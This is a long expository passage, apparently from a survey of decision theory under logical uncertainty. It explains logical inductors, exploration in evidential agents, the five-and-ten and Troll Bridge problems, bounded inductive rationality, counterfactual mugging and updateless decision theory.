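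Suppose that f is a slow program that always outputs 0 or 1, and that on each day n the market prices both "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" at 60 cents. A trader sells one share of each and collects $1.20. Exactly one of the sentences is true, so the trader will pay out $1 and keep 20 cents.

The trader can't be sure of this profit straight away, because until the deductive process has settled f(n), what it has published might not rule out that both sentences are true. The trader would then lose 80 cents. It therefore waits for the answer before selling another pair, so it never risks more than 80 cents, and after 50 pairs it has made ten dollars. If the prices kept adding up to $1.20, its winnings would grow without limit.

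Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation in general by valuing a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world on day n labels each sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, across all days and plausible worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A trader can do this even if none of its shares ever pays out. For example, suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but can't settle either sentence. A trader that buys A at 20 cents and B at 30 cents has spent 50 cents on shares that are together worth at least a dollar in every plausible world.

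A market is a logical inductor if it satisfies the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficient trader exploit it. The criterion weakens the Dutch book standard in the way Hacking and Eells had wanted. A bookmaker who knows a digit of pi can still win some money, but no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money at limited risk.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Traders must also respond continuously to prices, so a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden jump in how much they buy. Without this rule, some sentences might have no price that balances the market. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, if traders buy it whenever it costs less than 50 cents and sell it otherwise. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

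Let p and q be the prices of "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1", and suppose the trader now sells (p + q − 1)/2 shares of each, or buys if that number is negative. If both prices are 60 cents, it sells a tenth of a share of each. If the market lowers both prices to 50 cents, the trader stops trading. It would also make no trades at prices of 30 and 70 cents, and traders with more information about f can push the market towards a particular pair of prices.

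The full algorithm does this for all efficient traders at once:

1. List every efficient trader by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit. A program that overruns its limit makes no trade that day. The kth trader joins the market on day k.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, create a version with a budget of b dollars. Its trades shrink whenever they could otherwise take its losses past b in some plausible world.
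3. Combine all these versions into a single trading firm, multiplying the trades of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b).
4. On each day n, search for prices at which the firm's trades that day can't gain more than 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

The weights limit the firm's total possible losses to two dollars. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm would share in that trader's unlimited gains and exploit the market too. But step 4 limits the firm's gains to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds a dollar. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

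Suitable prices always exist. The proof uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm wants to buy, or lowers it by the number it wants to sell, stopping at 0 or 1. Since the firm's trades vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for a dollar, or sells it for nothing, and it can't profit from any of these. The algorithm tries finite lists of fractions one after another until it finds prices that are close enough.

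### What a logical inductor comes to believe

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that each sentence's price converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent. Theorems approach 1, refutable sentences approach 0, and sentences that the axioms leave open converge to prices strictly in between. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is one of these open sentences, so the limiting prices don't satisfy Gaifman's condition. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor's price on day n for "no proof of at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction" approaches 1 as n increases.

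A program could achieve convergence alone by giving every sentence a probability of 0 and changing it to 1 on finding a proof. A logical inductor can also learn to assign high probabilities to sentences before they are proved. Suppose that two differently written programs always agree, and that this is provable in Peano arithmetic for each input, but only by running both programs for an enormous time. The sentences "the programs agree on input n" are quick to write down, and the probability the inductor gives the nth one on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long its proof would be. An agent facing a copy of itself written as a different program would need this kind of knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

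Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient trader could find. One example may be the digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that nobody could calculate more than the first few of these digits. If no efficient method can pick out positions where 7 is unusually common or rare, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents and stays near there until the deductive process reaches the answer.

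Calibration is harder to guarantee. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be true. For a logical inductor, the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents returns to about 80% infinitely often, and if the proportion converges, it converges to about 80%. In between, it can be far off. Suppose that sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that the sentences in each group are all true or all false, depending on whether some unpredictable digit is even. A sensible price for each sentence is 50 cents. But after a large group turns out true, the great majority of the sentences priced at 50 cents so far will have been true. The guarantee is stronger for sentences spaced far enough apart that a trader can learn how each one turned out before the market prices the next.

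A logical inductor also has accurate beliefs about its own prices. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". As n grows, its price on day n approaches 80 cents, getting so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it will fall on. A reflective oracle handles the liar paradox by randomising, whereas a logical inductor's prices are deterministic and only look random to the traders.

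A logical inductor's current probabilities also get ever closer to what it expects its later probabilities to be. It won't give a sentence a low probability while expecting to give it a high one tomorrow. Roughly, its probability for a sentence, conditional on its later probability for that sentence being above 95%, is at least about 95%. Garrabrant and colleagues state this theorem with a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, because an agent shouldn't defer to its later probabilities for sentences that refer to those exact probabilities.

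All of this follows from the single requirement that no efficient trader can exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that writers on the subject have wanted. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation in practice, and proved that it has ten more. No algorithm could have all 17, because some conflict.

### Guarantees that hold only in the long run

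None of these theorems constrains the prices on a particular day. We could set every price of a logical inductor to zero on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one bad day. The theorems would therefore not help an agent that had to decide on day 23.

We also cannot work out in general how long to wait for a price to settle near its limit. The limiting prices are coherent, so no program can compute them, by Mercier and colleagues' theorem. If a program could tell us, for any sentence, a day after which its price would stay within a given distance of the limit, we could compute the limit by waiting until that day. So no such program exists, and Mercier and colleagues' complaint about priors that we can only approximate also applies to these limiting prices.

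Defenders of logical induction often reply that much of theoretical computer science consists of results about the long run, and that the algorithm was meant to show that one algorithm could have all these properties, not to be run. This is a fair answer to anyone who expected a practical method, but it doesn't help an agent with a deadline. Defenders also compare logical induction to statistical learning theory, but the most useful results in that field give bounds on how much data is enough.

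The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To check a candidate set of prices, it has to consider every way of assigning true or false to the sentences that the firm trades. For 100 sentences there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰, and the search may go through a huge number of candidates. The algorithm therefore does far more work than any of the traders it protects itself against. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), adds that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent, so there may be a more principled account of how one piece of reasoning should change a probability.

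The algorithm also has no way to select the sentences that matter to a decision. It assigns probabilities to whatever sentences its traders trade, whether or not anything depends on them. A person deciding whether to cooperate with her twin would concentrate on the few sentences that matter to the choice, and stop once the answer was clear enough.

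## Choosing actions under logical uncertainty

A logically omniscient agent can't use EDT to compare actions, because it gives probability zero to every action it won't take. But an agent with a logical inductor may still be unsure, when it has to choose, what its own program will output. The obvious proposal is to use the inductor's prices as the agent's probabilities and apply EDT to them.

The guarantees for logical inductors concern long sequences of sentences, so suppose that the agent faces a new decision each day. On day n its program is Aₙ() and its payoff is Uₙ(). For each action a, the agent calculates

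Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a) = Σᵤ u × Pₙ(Aₙ = a and Uₙ = u) / Pₙ(Aₙ = a)

where Pₙ gives the price of a sentence on day n and the sum runs over the possible payoffs u. It then takes the action with the highest value. The inductor is pricing sentences about a program that uses those same prices, but this doesn't start an endless regress, because the market sets its prices for day n without waiting for the agent's output.

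The proposal looks promising in the twins' game. If the inductor has learned that the two programs always agree, the price of "both cooperate" is close to the price of "I cooperate", so the agent expects about 2 from cooperating. By the same reasoning it expects about 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Nobody has to tell it where its twin is or how the two programs depend on each other. However, this reasoning requires accurate conditional prices for both actions, even one the agent never takes.

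### Bets on actions the agent never takes

Garrabrant (2017) tried the proposal on the five-and-ten problem in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. We would like to prove that the agent eventually learns to take the ten-dollar bill, but we can't, because with some logical inductors it never does.

Suppose that on some day the price of "the agent takes the 10" is 0.001 dollars, and the price of "the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing" is 0.0009. If the agent is going to take the 5, both sentences are false and both prices are nearly right. But the agent divides the second price by the first and concludes that the 10 has a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of paying ten dollars. It therefore expects one dollar from taking the 10, so it takes the 5.

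A trader that knows better can't profit much from this mistake. It could buy a share of "the agent takes the 10 and gets 10" for 0.0001 dollars, funded by selling a tenth of a share of "the agent takes the 10". This is a bet on what the 10 pays, called off if the agent doesn't take it. The agent takes the 5, so both holdings become worthless and the trader gains nothing. The trader could also sell shares of "the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing" and gain 0.0009 dollars on each. But if the prices fall towards zero fast enough from day to day, the total gain is limited, however quickly the trader increases its orders. The logical induction criterion rules out only unlimited gains, so the mistake can last forever.

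In the original five-and-ten problem, the agent concluded from a spurious proof that the 10 was worthless. Here the error comes from dividing one price by another when both are close to zero, and no proof is involved.

### Forced exploration

One remedy is to make the agent occasionally try every action. Under epsilon-exploration, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, the agent ignores its calculation with a small probability ε and does something else. If ε is 0.01 and an exploring agent picks one of the two bills at random, it takes the 10 about one day in 200, even when it prefers the 5.

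The agent now takes the 10 one day in 200, and on those days a share in "the agent takes the 10 and gets 10" pays a dollar. The share is therefore worth half a cent. At the old ratio, it would cost only about a twentieth of a cent, while a share in "the agent takes the 10" would cost about half a cent. A trader who bought the underpriced share every day would gain about 0.45 cents a day on average, and the total profit would grow without limit, so no logical inductor can keep such prices. The agent's estimate for the 10 rises towards ten dollars, and the agent starts taking the 10 on purpose.

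This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. If it explored every 200th day, the inductor would learn the schedule, and on other days the price of "the agent takes the 10" could fall towards zero as before. The agent could then have accurate beliefs about the 10 on day 200 and absurd ones on day 201. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent that is too sure of its next action takes a different one. The agent's confidence then triggers exploration, so it can't confidently predict that it won't explore.

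An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from unpredictable exploration, because exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action at random, and taking the same action as a policy may have other consequences. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if she thought she could get away with it.

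Suppose the job is worth 10 to the agent and stealing is worth another 5. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing an anomaly, so an agent that steals while exploring still gets the job and receives 15. It learns that stealing is better than honesty. But if it then decides to steal, the interviewer notices and doesn't hire it, and it gets nothing.

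Further experience may not stop the agent from switching between honesty and stealing. If the agent judges stealing by its average result so far, a few rejections will bring the average below 10 and the agent will become honest again. Its only thefts will then be exploratory ones, which succeed, so the average will rise until the agent steals on purpose again.

The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees the agent's normal choice but not its random ones. An agent that normally takes one box gets 1,000,000 dollars, and when it occasionally explores by taking both, it gets 1,001,000. It therefore learns to take both boxes, and its usual payoff drops to 1,000 dollars. If it then explores by taking one box, it finds the box empty. Exploration makes the agent's choice independent of the prediction, much as an intervention does in CDT, so an evidential agent that learns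 from its exploration can end up two-boxing.

### Troll Bridge

Exploration resembles the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it can prove it won't take. Both sometimes make the agent act against its own judgement. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits all its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem on which agents with either safeguard fail.

The agent would like to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the first version, the troll does this if Peano arithmetic, which the agent uses to reason, is inconsistent:

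| | Peano arithmetic is consistent | Peano arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Don't cross | 0 | 0 |

The agent uses proof-based UDT, so it looks for a proof of the best payoff first, and for each payoff it considers crossing before staying. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Peano arithmetic can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that C is provable, and that the agent crosses.
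2. Not crossing provably pays 0, so the agent would cross only if it had found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. Crossing then provably has two different payoffs, so it is provable that the agent doesn't cross.
4. Anything follows from a false "if", so it is also provable that crossing pays 10. The agent looks for this proof first, so Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent crosses.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
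6. So if C is provable, C is true.

C is provable by Löb's theorem, so the agent has a proof that crossing yields −10 and another that not crossing yields 0. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent has no proof of a better outcome, so it does not cross, even though the bridge is safe.

Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, which makes it certain that the bridge would explode when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing the bridge. Demski doesn't object to the decision. An agent that acts only on proofs could never prove the bridge safe, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

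Demski compares the case to the standard objection to EDT, illustrated by the toxoplasmosis problem. In both, a hidden fault causes harm and also makes the agent more likely to take a certain action, which the agent avoids because it would be a sign of the fault. One reader pointed out that the argument depends heavily on the details of the agent's program. Demski replied that we can change the troll to match the program, so that it still punishes an agent that crosses for a bad reason.

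### The bridge for agents that can take risks

An agent that weighs risks should do better, since it can cross if it thinks its logic is probably sound. Demski's second agent has coherent probabilities and a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing and stay if it assigns probability 0 to staying. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

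1. Suppose again that C is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent gives every provable sentence probability 1. If its probability of crossing were above 0, it would therefore expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, and it would stay.
3. So it must have crossed because its probability of crossing was 0, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. C is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

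The agent expects −10 from crossing, so it stays. If it gave itself a 1% chance of crossing for a bad reason, crossing should be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss either. The agent would still give up the 10 points if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

This agent is logically omniscient. Demski argues that the trouble remains without omniscience, as long as the agent respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Consider an agent that uses a logical inductor with exploration and meets the bridge every day. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Let Cₙ be "if the agent crosses on day n, it gets −10". The argument for this agent would go roughly like this:

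1. Suppose the inductor's list of theorems includes Cₙ by day n.
2. Traders can bet on a published theorem without risk, so its price is close to a dollar. Exploration keeps the price of "the agent crosses" well above zero, so the agent expects about −10 from crossing.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if a proof of Cₙ is available in time, Cₙ is true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length would then supply the proof.

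Demski states that the agent eventually stops crossing, though he omits the proof. It might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on nearly every trip, then find the argument and never cross by choice again.

Readers have questioned whether the argument works for agents with limited reasoning. Such an agent could cross without a proof, using a rule of thumb that gives a 99% chance of a safe crossing, so crossing isn't in itself a sign that something has gone wrong. The argument works only if the proof arrives before the agent decides and overrides everything the agent has learned from experience. In an ordinary logical inductor, the proof can override experience because a trader can place a very large bet on a published theorem and outweigh every trader that has correctly predicted safe crossings. A market that limited such bets might block the argument, but its prices would also respond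 more slowly to genuine proofs.

An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning may also fail to cross. If it starts pessimistic and tries the bridge only while exploring, it gets −10 every time. But an optimistic agent of the same kind crosses from the first day and keeps crossing. Demski thinks neither agent reasons badly, since each responds sensibly to what it sees. Troll Bridge is different because logical reasoning leads the agent to refuse to cross, whatever it believed at the start.

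The result shows a drawback of the chicken rule. The rule sometimes makes an agent act for a reason other than the merits of the action, and the troll can punish the agent for that. But without the rule, an agent can reject good actions because it has proved that it won't take them. These spurious proofs are the more common danger, so Demski doesn't recommend dropping the rule until there is another way to exclude them.

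### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

One reader restated the first agent's reasoning to make it sound sensible: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that my logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up, and I should not cross.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she gives up a winning line. The reader replied that the inference can be sound. If a player's skill varies from day to day, her wish to make a strange move may be evidence that she is having a bad day.

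Demski conceded this point, but he still thought the reasoning was circular if the move looks bad only because of what making it would show about the player. This objection may not apply to the proof-based agent, which has an independent reason not to cross, since it can't know that the bridge is safe and it never takes risks. The probabilistic agent can take risks, and its only reason for expecting an explosion is the circular one.

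According to another reader, the agent's conditional beliefs would be right for an observer. Someone who knew the agent's source code and saw it step onto the bridge should infer that its reasoning had failed. On this view, the agent should instead ask what its crossing would cause, and crossing doesn't cause arithmetic to be inconsistent. This brings back CDT's way of evaluating actions, which requires a causal graph that the agent's source code doesn't supply.

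Another objection is that a suitable troll could defeat almost any agent. Suppose the troll counts an agent as crossing for a bad reason whenever crossing provably leads to −10. The argument then works against agents that evaluate actions in very different ways. Demski replied that this definition assumes that proofs are the right way to judge an action, which supporters of other theories needn't accept. A troll is an objection to a theory only if the theory's supporters would agree that the reason the troll punishes is bad.

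In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggests that there may be no single correct procedure for evaluating actions that the agent won't take. Probability theory lets people start from very different beliefs, as long as each person's beliefs are coherent. A theory of counterfactuals might similarly allow many answers, subject to a few constraints. The Troll Bridge argument would then fail at the step from "it is provable that crossing ends badly" to "the agent doesn't cross", because the agent could accept the proof without expecting crossing to end badly. But an agent also needs to take some proofs of this form seriously, such as a proof that a bridge will collapse under its weight. The constraints would have to distinguish these cases, which is much of the original problem.

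### Asymptotic decision theory

Researchers looked early on for ways to make logical inductors evaluate actions properly. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* sketched a series of agents, each of which uses the behaviour of other agents in the series and the predictions of various traders to learn how to achieve its goals.

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a proposal that came after EDT with exploration. It uses embedders, functions that take an agent and return a decision problem containing that agent. An embedder therefore has a gap where different agents can go. Demski and Garrabrant had argued that finding this gap was most of the work in solving the five-and-ten problem.

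The theory's optimality argument concerns the limit of the agent's action as a parameter ε shrinks to zero, which is not necessarily computable. Critics proposed counterexamples in which the environment contains another agent of the same kind, such as a game of chicken between two of them. A defender answered that an embedder can't contain the limiting agent if its action can't be computed, although a version of the chicken game makes sense if both players use the same fixed ε. The write-up describes the theory as a possible candidate for progress and basic questions about its performance as unsettled.

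### Bounded inductive rationality

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) define rewards only for the actions an agent takes, not for those it could have taken instead. The agent faces a sequence of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option in every round and gives its own estimate of the reward, called its promise.

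The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

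In the five-and-ten problem, suppose taking the 10 earns a reward of 1 and taking the 5 earns 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends the 10 and promises 1. An agent could keep taking the 5 and estimating 0.5 only if this hypothesis failed its tests, but it passes every one. The agent's own estimate must therefore be 1 from some round onwards. The first condition then requires the agent to earn 1 on average, so it takes the 10 almost every time.

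The theory also handles a problem that is contradictory for a logically omniscient agent. A safe option pays 0.5, and a risky one pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 if it chooses the risky one. An omniscient agent that foresees choosing the safe option would prefer the risky one, and if it foresees choosing the risky option, it would prefer the safe one. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the safe option, because the hypothesis "choose the safe option and get 0.5" always proves correct.

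Economists and computer scientists often judge a learner by its regret, which is how much less it earned than it would have by always choosing the best option. Minimising regret leads to a bad choice here. If the agent always plays safe, it earns 0.5 a round, but the risky option would have paid 1 each time, so its regret is 0.5 a round. If it plays safe in half the rounds, each option would have paid an average of 0.5 if the agent had stuck to it. The agent earns 0.25 a round, so its regret is 0.25. This is the lowest possible regret for an agent that doesn't randomise, but the agent earns half as much as it would by always playing safe.

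A randomising agent can do better by this measure if its random choices are independent of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality should require randomising. They reject expected utility with a logical inductor for the same reason, since it needs random exploration to work. They conjecture that a logical inductor with random or pseudorandom choices could be used to build one of their agents.

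Their own construction is an auction in which hypotheses bid each round for control of the agent. Each bids the reward it promises or, if it has less wealth than that, all its wealth. The winner pays its bid, chooses the option and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance so that it can bid again. In round n, hypothesis i might receive 1/(n × i²). By round 1,000 the first hypothesis would have received about 7.5 in total, enough for at most 18 such failures. Its allowance never runs out, so the agent never stops testing it, but the tests become rarer and their average loss per round goes to zero.

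The auction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it must take longer, since apart from trivial cases, no such agent can run within the time limit that defines its hypotheses. The gap in running time is much smaller than the one between a logical inductor and its traders.

They prove several guarantees about average rewards:

- If some option always pays at least a certain amount when the agent takes it, and an efficient program can identify the option and the amount, the agent earns at least that much on average.
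- If the rewards of some option look random to any program with the agent's computing power, the agent earns at least their average. For example, it learns to prefer a sure 0.6 to a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of pi is a 1, assuming that no efficient method predicts those digits.

The first guarantee implies that the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, at least with a perfect predictor, because one-boxing then always pays a million. It also implies that the agent learns to cross the troll's bridge in the first version of the problem. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, crossing always yields 10, and the agent needs only a good record of crossing, not a proof that crossing is safe. A troll that punished the agent's tests could still keep it from crossing, as it could with a pessimistic agent that learns from rewards.

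Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. Each earns 2 from cooperating, so it has to repeatedly test a hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 3. If the other agent happens to defect in the same rounds, the test yields 1 and the hypothesis fails. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that play can also come arbitrarily close to any other pattern in which each player earns more than the 1 it could guarantee by itself. For example, the players could take turns exploiting each other, for an average of 1.5 each. The theory doesn't predict which pattern they will settle into.

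The security guard's problem also remains. If the interviewer overlooks rare thefts, an agent that rarely tests the hypothesis "steal and get 15" gets 15 each time it does. The agent can't go on rejecting a hypothesis with a good record, so it has to steal more often, until the interviewer stops hiring it and the hypothesis's record gets worse.

These guarantees all concern the long run, so they offer no guidance to an agent that faces a decision only once. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify the best way for an agent to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. Their agents need not have coherent beliefs, even in the limit, and whether a stronger criterion could require coherence is an open question.

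### Recent work

A commenter whose work contributed to the paper by Meulemans and colleagues described the paper's reflective universal inductor as halfway between reflective oracles and logical induction. Agents that use this inductor can still hold false beliefs about actions they never take.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask when an agent would keep its own way of making decisions over time. Earlier work assumed agents that had to prove their actions met some standard. Löb's theorem was an obstacle for that work, because such an agent can't prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. Demski and colleagues sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory. The results concern whether an agent would approve of its later decisions, and they don't supply the missing values for untaken actions.

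### Whether better foundations would help

Logical induction produced a theory of probability for limited reasoners by weakening the Dutch book argument for the laws of probability. Demski hoped to do something similar for decision theory. He set out to justify as many of its axioms as possible by showing that an agent that breaks them can be led into sure losses, and then to relax these arguments for agents with limited processing power. In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, he reports deriving a version of Jeffrey's evidential theory in which probabilities and utilities can be infinitesimal, but he left limited processing power for later work.

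One of the inventors of logical induction doubted that the project would help with naturalised decision theory. He took Demski to be arguing by analogy that expected utility theory is to naturalised decision theory what probability theory is to logical uncertainty. In this analogy, Dutch book arguments had led to progress on logical uncertainty, so similar arguments about preferences should lead to progress on naturalised decision theory.

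The critic first doubted that Dutch books had led to the invention of logical induction, and he thought it easy to find such a justification once a theory exists. Demski replied that a justification found afterwards can still be fruitful. Some machine learning methods worked before anyone could explain why, and the explanation then suggested new methods. The critic had already admitted that he wasn't firmly committed to this objection. It is the weaker of his two, because the logical induction criterion is a relaxed Dutch book condition regardless of what its inventors had in mind.

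His main objection to the analogy was that logical uncertainty is in a way probability theory with limited resources, whereas naturalised decision theory "is not about resource bounded Expected Utility Theory". If the analogy worked perfectly, it would give us preferences over worlds that contain the agent, but he thought existing theories combined with logical inductors could nearly provide those already.

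The first half of this claim holds up well. As a logical inductor gets more time, its prices approach coherent probabilities, so it differs from ordinary probability theory mostly because it has limited computation. The second half holds up less well, because the agent's difficulties remain even when we give it unlimited computation. An agent that knows everything about its own program still divides zero by zero when it evaluates the actions it won't take. Proof-based UDT with a halting oracle still doesn't cross the bridge. Two identical agents with a reflective oracle know all they need to about each other, but whether they cooperate still depends on what their theory allows them to suppose.

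Bounded inductive rationality is some evidence for Demski's side. It applies the idea behind logical induction directly to choices, by requiring the agent to test any hypothesis that could do better, and it solves the five-and-ten problem for an agent with limited computation. But it does this by replacing the expected utility of an untaken action with a record of tests, rather than by giving expected utility better foundations, so it gives no guidance about an action the agent hasn't yet tried.

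Demski thought most of the disagreement was about whether expected utility theory is already well understood. The usual arguments for it seemed circular to him. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from axioms about preferences between gambles, but they took the probabilities in the gambles as given. Dutch book arguments derive the laws of probability, but they assume the agent values bets by their expected utility. He wanted to justify the laws of probability and expected utility together, and thought the attempt might lead to a more general decision theory.

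A third participant suspected that the idea of an agent with a utility function over the physical world that contains it might be mistaken. The arguments for having such a function assume unlimited computation and a view of the world from outside. Working out which parts of them hold without those assumptions could show what to use instead. This is a reason to study the foundations even if the critic is right about the analogy.

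Demski also said that naturalised decision theory wasn't quite what he was hoping for. The most he had concrete reason to expect was a decision theory for logically uncertain agents whose choices stay consistent over time, without anyone having to specify how long the agent should run its inductor before choosing.

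## Committing to policies before learning logical facts

An agent is consistent over time if, in each situation, it does what it would earlier have wanted itself to do there. Agents that use CDT or EDT can be inconsistent even if they reason perfectly and their goals never change.

### The card game

Demski and Garrabrant show how with a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She may show it to Bob, who then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if it is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes. He can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks, and they play only once.

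Suppose Alice has a low card. If she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and Bob thinks she would have hidden either card, p is 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. Showing it therefore looks better. But if Alice has a policy of showing low cards, Bob will infer from a hidden card that it is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
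|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Show only a low card | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Show only a high card | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Always show | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Before the deal, Alice would want to commit to never showing her card, because the commitment would lose her 25 cents when the card is low but save her 75 cents when it is high.

An agent that chooses as Alice would have before the deal uses policy selection. It compares whole policies using its prior, picks the best, and then does what that policy prescribes for the observations it gets. Soares and Fallenstein point out that such an agent can always imitate one that first updates on its observations and then picks an action, because updating and then choosing is itself a policy. An agent that updates first cannot always imitate one that uses policy selection.

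### Counterfactual mugging

According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the best-known problem of this kind in March 2009. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, it gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

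A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950 dollars before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen tails, paying loses 100 dollars and gains nothing. CDT and EDT therefore refuse, although both would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand, as the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes. Before the toss, either kind of agent would spend up to 4,950 dollars on a device that forced it to pay. Policy-evidential theory also refuses, because it conditions on the agent's plan only for future steps.

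Critics of paying say the argument for it is circular, because it averages over heads and tails when the dispute is about whether heads should still matter to someone who has seen tails. Defenders answer with a symmetrical version, in which the predictor asks for 100 dollars whichever way the coin lands, and gives 10,000 dollars to an agent that would also have paid on the other side. Agents that pay on both sides then gain 9,900 dollars every time, and agents that refuse gain nothing. This shows without averaging that ignoring the other outcome can be costly, but it doesn't settle the original case, where an agent that pays on tails ends up poorer.

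The best policy also depends on which predictors the agent might meet. Suppose another predictor gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would refuse the first one. If the agent will meet exactly one of them, paying is the better policy only when the chance of meeting the first is above about 67%.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* still recommends paying, but as a way of cooperating with one's past self. On this view, an ordinary theory of choice can correctly imply that paying gains nothing now, and the reason to pay comes from outside that theory.

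### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory. His agent is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sense data, and returns an output Y. The world is another program, which calls S at various points. For each possible Y, the agent considers how the world program would run if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the Y with the best expected result.

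In counterfactual mugging, the world program uses S's output on the input "tails" both to determine whether the agent pays if the coin lands tails and to determine what the predictor foresees if it lands heads. The agent weighs both branches by their original probabilities, so it pays.

Dai's agent never explicitly updates its probabilities, but it can still respond to evidence. In another of his examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability of red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the colour drawn. After one red ball, its input is "red". S receives this input only in orders of drawing that begin with red, and the next ball is also red in four ninths of them, so the best output is 4/9, the same probability that Bayesian updating gives.

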